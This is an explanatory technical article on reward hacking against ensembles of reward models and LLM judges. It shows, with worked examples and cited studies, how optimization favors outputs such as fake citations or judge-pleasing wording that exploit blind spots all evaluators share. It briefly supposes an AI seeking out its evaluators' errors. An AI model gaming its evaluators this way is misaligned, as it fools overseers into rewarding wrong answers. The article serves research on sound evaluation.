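# How optimization against several evaluators exploits the errors they share

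## Reward models, ensembles and optimization pressure

An evaluator ensemble is a group of automated graders whose scores or verdicts a developer combines into one. Developers use ensembles to train language models and to choose among their outputs, because any single grader makes mistakes that training against it tends to exploit. Combining several graders should help where one catches what another misses, but it does little about mistakes that all of them make.

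The policy is the model whose outputs are scored. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. A language model's action is the reply it writes, so its policy is a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. An evaluator is any person or system that scores or accepts those replies. Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so automated ones do much of the scoring. These include reward models, which developers train on human preferences, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade replies.

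Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of replies and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. People supply judgments only in the second step, so the reward model's scores replace human judgments throughout the third, which can run for thousands or millions of batches of text.

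### Learning scores from preferences

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and reply into a single number. Its training data record, for a prompt $x$, which of two replies a person preferred. To get from such choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

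$$P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. One can therefore add any constant $C(x)$ to the scores of all replies to a prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, without changing how well the model fits the data. With a single reward model this is harmless when choosing among replies to the same prompt, since the ranking stays the same. With several it can wreck the combination. Suppose reward models A and B score replies to one prompt, and B's scores all happen to lie ten points below A's. The lower of the two scores is then always B's, and an ensemble that takes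 the minimum ranks the replies exactly as B alone would. Raise B's scores by twenty points, which leaves its fit to the preferences untouched, and A alone decides. A median fails in the same way: with three models at offsets of minus ten, zero and ten, the middle model supplies it every time. (A mean escapes the problem within a prompt, because the constants add the same amount to every candidate.)

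Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward-model ensembles at Google, remove the freedom by adding a small penalty to the training loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\eta$ a small positive number. Shifting both scores by $C$ changes their sum by $2C$, so the penalty picks out one value of the constant. Reward models trained on labels for single replies, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not have this problem.

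Evaluators can also differ in scale. If one model's scores spread over twenty points and another's over two, the first will dominate their average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore subtract an offset from each evaluator's scores and divide by a scale factor, setting both on data kept separate from training and testing. They point out that applying the same correction to every prompt can still leave offsets on particular prompts.

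### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own. An early and widely copied prompt, which Lambert reproduces, contains a user's question and two answers, with instructions to ignore their length and order and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Other judges grade one answer at a time. A developer can also put a correct answer in the prompt for comparison, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists as one way to make verdicts more reliable. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge without a correct answer to compare against, called a reference-free judge, can assess only whether an answer looks correct, which is less informative on problems where answers are hard to check.

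When an evaluator accepts or rejects answers and the experimenter knows which are right, three measures describe its performance. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Discrimination is the first rate minus the second, so a perfect evaluator scores 1 and one that accepts everything scores 0. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which tests panels of language models on database queries, uses the same difference under its statistical name, Youden's J. Unlike accuracy, discrimination does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers are right, an evaluator that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its discrimination is still 0.

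When a judge is used for training, its false-positive rate matters separately from its overall accuracy, because training reinforces every wrong answer the judge accepts. A summary score can hide a high false-positive rate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on checking citations and found that some with similar F1, a common single-number measure of a classifier's accuracy, differed substantially in false-positive rate.

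### Applying optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure selects or trains outputs for a high score. The simplest procedure is best-of-n, which samples $n$ replies from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights, but the selected replies follow a new distribution. One measure of the pressure is $n$.

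A second measure, which also works for training, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the optimized policy favours replies that the starting policy rarely produced. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the divergence is at most

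$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. Much of the literature treats this expression as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples one draws, the most that selection can do is return the better output every time, at a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit. The bound is close to the truth when every single output is so improbable that the $n$ samples almost never repeat, as one would expect for long replies.

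Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It raises the probability of replies that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Lambert calls such a penalty the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026. A larger $\lambda$ means less optimization pressure. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes small updates and clips its objective so that moving a probability far in one update doesn't improve the objective further. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), popular for training on reasoning tasks, compares each reply's score with the scores of other replies to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to predict scores.

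Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how DPO skips both the separate reward model and the sampling of new replies during optimization. DPO can still optimize the policy against an automated evaluator when the evaluator chooses the preferred reply in each pair. Zhou's experiments use DPO this way, pairing answers the judge accepted with answers it rejected.

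### How the true score rises and then falls

Researchers had often noticed that optimizing too hard against a reward model made outputs worse, but measuring the effect would have taken a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. They used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

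The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy and its training set. In the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions in a run up to $n = 60{,}000$.

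In the standard picture of reward hacking, or overoptimization, the evaluator's score rises while true quality stays flat or falls. Random error in the proxy does not fully explain this. If the proxy score were the gold score, which stands in for true quality, plus well-behaved independent noise such as Gaussian noise, harder selection would partly favor lucky noise but still raise the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues prove this and infer from the observed fall in gold score that there must be another cause. Their gold score also comes from a model, so their curves measure departure from that model's scores, which may not match human judgments.

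Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. In their setup, the KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same optimization pressure under both methods. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

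Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt to study the effect of more preference data. They found that the peak gain in gold score grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Across the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fits about equally well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

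### Combining several evaluators

More data thus improves a single reward model slowly, and developers have turned to ensembles of several models, which reduce reward hacking in a number of experiments. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the members' scores for one reply, $\bar r$ their mean and $s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$ their variance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three rules for combining the scores, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. The table applies each rule to two invented cases. In the first, four members score a reply at 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 and the fifth scores it at −1.0. In the second, all five score it at 2.0.

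| Rule | Combined score | One member dissents | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r$ | 1.36 | 2.0 |
| Median | middle value of the $r_i$ | 1.90 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\bar r - s$ | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus multiple of variance | $\bar r - \lambda s^2$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 2.0 |

When four members score a reply high and one scores it low, the median is high and the minimum is the low score. If the four high scores are errors, the minimum is the better rule. Coste and colleagues recommend it, arguing that a single member that does not overestimate the reply is enough to prevent overoptimization. If the low score is wrong, the minimum undervalues a good reply. When the verdicts are accept or reject, the minimum rule accepts only what every member accepts. In the last column all five scores are 2.0, so every rule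 gives 2.0, whatever the reply is worth.

Human reviewers have limited time, so they often see only the outputs that automated evaluators dispute or doubt. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of language models that simulate users' answers, tests a filter of this type, which keeps the 80% of comparisons on which the simulators disagree least and refers the rest. With such a filter, an output that every evaluator wrongly approves never reaches a person. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an idea of how often all the models on a panel agree on a wrong answer when nobody is optimizing against the panel. On six of 198 difficult science questions, four models from different families agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in an unexpected format, which leaves four real errors, or 2% of the questions, that no check based on agreement could have flagged.

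## Why selecting for unanimous approval favours shared errors

The four models agreed on a wrong answer to 2% of difficult science questions without anyone selecting their answers for agreement. Optimizing against several evaluators favours outputs that they all approve, and this changes which errors matter.

A developer might check an ensemble before using it by having every evaluator grade a sample of ordinary outputs and comparing the grades with the truth. The evaluators' mistakes may look nearly independent because they fall on largely different outputs. But an error that all the evaluators share can escape this check if the outputs that trigger it are rare. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge's agreement with reference labels can improve while the judge keeps making a small class of mistakes that are too rare to affect the agreement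 figure but later dominate an optimized policy's outputs.

Optimization favors high-scoring outputs over typical ones. Under the minimum rule, a wrong output gets a high combined score only if it fools every evaluator, so selection removes those that fool only one. The outputs that every evaluator misjudges in the same direction form the ensemble's joint blind spot. They can make up most of the wrong outputs that survive selection, even when they are a tiny fraction of what the policy produces.

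Selection alone is enough to favor shared errors. In best-of-n sampling, the policy never receives a score, but the selected replies still tend to be ones the evaluators overrate. Decision theorists call the one-evaluator version the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose estimate is too high. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote its own prompts to score better with an LLM judge. One rewrite raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, although the system got no better at identifying defects. The record of earlier rewrites had given no sign that the judge was sensitive to keywords.

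### A worked example with three evaluators

Suppose three evaluators each accept 10% of wrong answers. One wrong answer in 100 has a feature that fools all three, say a plausible citation of a source that does not exist. On the other 99, each evaluator errs independently with probability 9.09%, which brings its total back to 10%. The share of wrong answers that pass all three is

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0909^3 \approx 0.0107,$$

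or 1.07%. With fully independent errors it would be $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Of the wrong answers that pass all three, 0.01/0.0107, or 93%, have the feature. Of the wrong answers that a single evaluator accepts, only 10% have it.

The developer's check could easily miss this. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is only 0.09, and a sample of 100 wrong answers has about a one-in-three chance of containing none that pass all three evaluators. The table varies only the number of evaluators.

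| Evaluators | Wrong answers that pass all | Same, if errors were independent | Share of passing wrong answers with the feature | Chance that at least one of 64 wrong candidates passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.82% | 1% | 55% | 69% |
| 3 | 1.07% | 0.1% | 93% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.001% | 99.9% | 47% |

Adding the second and third evaluators cuts the rate at which wrong answers get through almost tenfold. Adding the fourth and fifth barely lowers it further, because they can only remove errors that the first three have already mostly removed. The rate can't fall below 1%, however many evaluators of this type are added.

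The difference from independence matters more when a developer searches over many candidates. If a developer draws 64 candidates and all are wrong, as can happen when a question is too hard for the policy, the chance that at least one passes all three evaluators is 50%, compared with 6% if the evaluators' errors were independent. With 256 candidates, the chance is 94%, compared with 23%.

### From selection to training

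The same example carries over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the policy could take any form at all, the objective with penalty weight $\lambda$ would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

The formula multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Physicists have long known it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it for KL penalties in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

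Let the reward be 1 for unanimous approval and 0 otherwise, and let $e^{1/\lambda} = 1000$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.145. Answers with the feature start at 1% of wrong answers and get a weight of 0.01 × 1000 = 10. Those that pass by coincidence start at 0.074% and get a weight of 0.74. The rest, almost 99%, keep a weight of 0.99. The feature's share of wrong answers therefore rises from 1% to 10/11.73, or about 85%.

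Training against one evaluator at the same $\lambda$ would raise the feature's share only to about 10%, because that evaluator also accepts many wrong answers of other kinds. The policy trained against three evaluators therefore makes fewer errors than the policy trained against one, but most of its errors are of the one kind that none of the three can flag.

GRPO, which scores each reply against others to the same prompt, leads to a similar result. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that with rewards of 0 or 1 its optimal policy has the same exponential form and that, under mild assumptions, the probability of earning the reward settles above its starting level. The proof assumes nothing else about the reward, so it applies equally to a reward for fooling three evaluators. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which reinforces a rare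 shared error unusually strongly. When a fraction $p$ of replies pass, the normalized rewards of accepted and rejected replies differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when half of them pass and 9.7 when 1.07% do.

### Earlier statements of the argument

This worry predates work on panels of judges. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, discusses AI "helpers" that assist in training or overseeing a main system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal, and less likely to exploit one whose output has little to do with what training rewards, such as a tool for inspecting the system's internals. A main system that understood its own situation could exploit a helper even if training gave it no incentive to.

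Eisenstein and colleagues applied the idea to ensembles later that year. They call the relation between a language model and its reward model "semi-adversarial", because the language model can earn a high reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. Training also moves the language model's outputs away from the data the reward models learned from. Reward models that perform alike on familiar data can disagree on the new outputs, and an ensemble can use that disagreement. But the outputs can also move to regions where, in their account, all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way and so don't disagree.

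In recent work on LLM judges, Afrin and Shihab argue that adding judges with correlated errors increases the number of votes without a proportional gain in information. Wahi warns that repeatedly optimizing against one panel can expose blind spots its members share, and recommends testing whether exploits that work on one judge also work on the others, as well as measuring how much the judges agree.

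An AI system whose own goal is to get high evaluations would have a reason to work out where its evaluators err, and could find errors too rare for blind sampling to turn up. Training against evaluators need not produce such a system, since rewards shape a policy's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. Developers who aim for a better goal still have to judge whether training has instilled it, and errors in those judgments can shape the goal itself. The selection argument makes a weaker claim, which does not depend on which goal training produces.

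### Whether the policy can reach the error

Training can reward an output only after the policy has produced it. In theory, a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so the exponential formula multiplies the probability of every fooling output. But a real run draws a limited number of samples, so if a fooling output appears once in ten million replies, the evaluators' error on it may never affect training.

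Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much this matters with single judges. They studied 14 known patterns of degenerate answer that LLM judges sometimes mark as correct. They trained a small language model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using the judge's verdict as the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were right. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded replies it should earn per training step at the start, calculated by multiplying these two rates by the 256 replies in a step.

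Only 19 of the untouched policy's 174,760 replies fell into any of the 14 families of patterns. Three control runs from a policy with no patterns added showed no exploitation in 300 steps. For the other runs, the researchers therefore mixed the patterns into an earlier round of fine-tuning, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages so that common patterns were not always the ones the judge scored highest.

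Exploitation then took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone correctly predicted this pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's tendency to produce it did so in 2. Six further runs used only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the two rates predicted different patterns, and exposure predicted correctly in all six. This makes the objection from reachability a serious one, because even a thorough audit of the evaluators alone misses the policy's tendency to produce each pattern, which also helps decide the outcome.

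It also shows when the objection fails. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, and above that level the waiting time was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. For an ensemble, the rate at which all members accept the pattern is the natural counterpart of the judge's false-positive rate. In the worked example, a policy that got everything wrong would produce the shared feature in 2.56 of 256 replies per step, and every one would earn a reward. All the coincidental errors together would earn 0.19 rewards per step. If the threshold also applied to ensembles, which nobody has tested, the policy could learn the shared feature but not the coincidental errors.

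Larger training runs also let a policy learn more patterns. In the main runs, a pattern took hold after 234 to 804 replies containing it had been rewarded. The untouched policy would produce fewer than 0.03 such rewarded replies per step, even with a judge that accepted everything, so reaching 234 would take at least 7,800 steps of 256 replies. A run with more replies per step would need fewer steps.

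The study used only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with patterns that researchers already knew and no KL penalty. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Lyu and colleagues predict only which loophole comes first. In three of the four runs where they paired a frequent pattern with one that the judge accepted more readily, the frequent pattern took hold first, but the other had replaced it by the end of the run.

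### Staying near the starting policy

A KL penalty may not prevent a policy from exploiting shared errors. It keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the evaluators have presumably seen similar outputs and make few mistakes, but a policy can be close in KL divergence and still produce outputs that they judge badly. Restricting a policy to a set of outputs with starting probability $q$ moves it $\log(1/q)$ nats from the start. A policy whose every answer has the 1-in-100 feature is therefore only 4.6 nats away, and the trained distribution in the example is 3.9 nats away when only wrong answers are considered. If the policy initially answers a question correctly 1% of the time, learning to answer it correctly every time also moves it at least 4.6 nats, so a KL limit tight enough to rule out the policy that fools the evaluators also rules out the one that always answers correctly.

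Wahi uses an example with five possible outputs to show how harmful a nearby error can be. The most common output has a starting probability of 50% and a true value of zero, but the evaluator gives it the top score. Even best-of-2 lowers the expected true value from 0.31 to 0.18, and best-of-4 returns that output 94% of the time.

A KL limit gives a weak guarantee. If the evaluator's error always lies within a range of width $M$, Wahi's bound limits the change in average error to $M\sqrt{D/2}$ when the policy is optimized to a divergence of $D$ nats. At 2 nats the bound equals $M$, the largest change that range allows anyway. Eisenstein and colleagues add that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point wherever they can be confident of an improvement. They treat the KL penalty as a complement to better reward models, since it doesn't correct the reward models' errors.

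### Adding a sufficiently different evaluator

Adding one evaluator that doesn't share the others' weakness can greatly reduce the share of wrong answers that win unanimous approval. If a fourth evaluator rejects every answer with the shared feature and approves the other wrong answers at the same 9.09% rate as the first three, the share of wrong answers that pass every evaluator falls from 1.07% to 0.007%. With a fourth evaluator that has the same weakness as the first three, the share is 1.01%. Coste and colleagues base their case for the minimum rule on the possibility that one evaluator will lack the shared weakness, which is also the best reason to hope that ensembles can work under heavy optimization.

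There is some evidence that such evaluators exist. One judge that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted each of their 14 fooling texts on at most 0.4% of problems, and none of the six training runs against it led to exploitation. In a panel that required unanimous approval, it would presumably have blocked those texts whatever the other judges decided.

However, the new evaluator has to differ from the others on the feature they miss, and a low overall correlation with them does not guarantee that. It also has to be able to reject an answer on its own. If the developer averages the four verdicts instead, a wrong answer that fools the first three evaluators but not the fourth still scores 0.75, more than almost any other wrong answer.

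Fixing one shared error may also lead optimization to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a fixed rule that blocked one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that had taken hold first in the original run. Another pattern took hold instead, only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 in the other. The value of a new evaluator therefore depends on how much shared error remains after it joins, including kinds that nobody has yet listed.

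### Good outputs pass too

Selecting for unanimous approval does not in itself favor answers that fool every evaluator over good ones, since good answers also win unanimous approval. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the ideal solution approaches the starting policy with all rejected outputs removed as the KL penalty's weight shrinks towards zero. The accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities, so if correct answers were 30 times as common as fooling ones at the start, they still are in this limit.

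The harm from the joint blind spot therefore depends on how often the policy was initially right. The next table applies the exponential formula at the same $\lambda$ as before, generously assuming that the evaluators accept every correct answer.

| Correct before training | After training on one evaluator | On three with the shared error | On three with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 97% | 99.5% |
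| 1% | 9% | 46% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 33% |

The shared error hardly matters on questions that the policy often answers correctly. It accounts for most of the ensemble's shortfall relative to independent evaluators on very hard questions, whose answers are also the hardest for developers to check themselves. In every row, the ensemble with a shared error still does far better than a single evaluator.

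Real training can give worse results than the formula predicts, because an actual model cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman argues that as the KL penalty shrinks, such a model tends to collapse onto a few outputs that it can reliably get accepted. In a numerical illustration, a distribution that mostly repeats one output and has 98% of its outputs accepted beats one that keeps nearly the full variety of valid outputs but has 93% accepted. A stock phrase that every evaluator wrongly accepts may be easier to produce reliably than a correct solution to a hard problem. Some training recipes for long reasoning drop the KL penalty, so nothing in their objective favours variety.

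Evaluators also reject some correct answers. If each of the three independently accepts 90% of them, 73% pass all three, while answers with the shared feature always pass. GRPO makes a type of answer more common when the evaluators accept it more often than the average reply to the same prompt. It could therefore shift even a policy that mostly answers correctly toward answers with the feature, as long as the policy still sometimes produces them.

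## What the mathematics says about averaging, disagreement and search

The evaluators in the worked example accept or reject answers. When evaluators give numerical scores instead, averaging the scores cancels errors that differ between evaluators and keeps errors they share. Afrin and Shihab work out how much error remains in the average and how far a search over many candidates can exploit it.

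### Shared error and own error

After putting all the evaluators on a common scale, Afrin and Shihab write the score that evaluator $j$ gives to reply $y$ as

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the reply's true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that the evaluator adds to every reply to the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies from reply to reply. Since the offset absorbs any constant, $e_j$ averages zero over the candidates. In the simplest case, each error is the sum of a shared part and a part of the evaluator's own, $e_j = c + u_j$, where all the parts are independent and every $u_j$ has the same variance. Engineers call $c$ the common-mode error. The mean of $J$ evaluators then has an error with variance

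$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding evaluators shrinks $\operatorname{Var}(u)/J$ towards zero and leaves $\operatorname{Var}(c)$ as it was.

A common way to measure disagreement on a reply is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared error moves all the scores and their mean by the same amount, so it drops out. If the evaluators have the same offset on the prompt, the expected disagreement is

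$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The table compares three panels of five evaluators. Every evaluator has a total error variance of 1, and only the shared portion changes.

| Shared variance | Own variance | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The panel that disagrees most has the most accurate mean. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the panel in the last row, whose mean is barely more accurate than a single evaluator. Disagreement can still help a developer find ambiguous prompts or replies that one evaluator has badly misjudged, but it contains no information about $c$.

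The other combination rules also keep the shared error, because $c$ shifts the minimum and the median as much as the mean and doesn't change the spread.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the average of several reward models is close to the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, gains from optimizing the average carry over to the true reward. Errors that the models share limit how close their average can get to the true reward.

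### How many independent evaluators a panel is worth

Let every evaluator's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two evaluators' errors, which in the simple model is $\operatorname{Var}(c)/\sigma^2$. The variance of the mean's error is then $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

is the effective number of evaluators. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it corrects for respondents who resemble one another. However many evaluators a developer adds, the effective number stays below $1/\rho$.

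*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges nine LLM judges from seven model families are equivalent to. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators served as the truth. Over 1,000 items, the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, the best one could expect from averaging five judges is 1.96, and the ceiling for any number of judges is about 2.6. Two similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 for the nine judges, and a set of paired replies gave 1.99.

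Rewording the prompt or changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603.

Ambiguity probably explains some of the correlation, because the judges may share a reasonable reading of a sentence that most annotators rejected. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, Kohli found that the effective number was still only 2.67. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

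More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts. The errors of the ten resulting judges had a mean correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of replies. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

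The effective number measures how well errors cancel, but not how many errors there are. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models, with one prompt each, to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

It also gives little information about how often every evaluator is wrong at once. In the earlier three-evaluator example, each evaluator accepts 10% of wrong answers and each pair jointly accepts 1.82%. Those figures fix all the pairwise correlations, yet the share that all three accept could be anything from 0% to 1.82%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't generally determine the rate of unanimous errors and shows that this matters in practice. All 67 language models tested gave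 wrong answers to 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the excess is uncertain, but a developer who uses the minimum rule should measure unanimous errors directly.

### What a search over many candidates can exploit

In best-of-n sampling with $K$ candidates, the overstatement is the amount by which the winner's mean score exceeds its true quality. Part of it is the average offset for the prompt, which doesn't affect which candidate wins. Leaving that constant out, Afrin and Shihab prove that

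$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The proof assumes the mean's error is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. If the error is normal, $v$ is its variance.

The argument is short. Let $z_k$ be the error of the mean score on candidate $k$. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest $z_k$, and for any positive number $\lambda$,

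$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max z_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max z_k}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}.$$

These steps use, in order, Jensen's inequality, the fact that the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, and the sub-Gaussian assumption. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives an upper limit of $\log K/\lambda + \lambda v/2$. This limit is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals the bound. The candidates' errors need not be independent of one another or of quality.

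The next table works out the bound for normal errors when each evaluator's error has variance 1.

| Panel | $v$ | Bound for $K = 64$ | Bound for $K = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1 | 2.88 | 4.08 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.23 | 3.16 |
| Infinitely many, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.82 |

Five independent evaluators give a smaller bound than any number of evaluators correlated at 0.5. Increasing the correlated panel from five evaluators to infinitely many lowers its bound by less than a tenth. Searching more candidates can also undo the benefit of the panel. An infinite panel with correlation 0.5 has the same bound on 4,096 candidates as a single evaluator has on 64.

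These are upper bounds, and actual overstatement is usually lower because a candidate can also be selected for its high quality. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with normally distributed errors and quality. Average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

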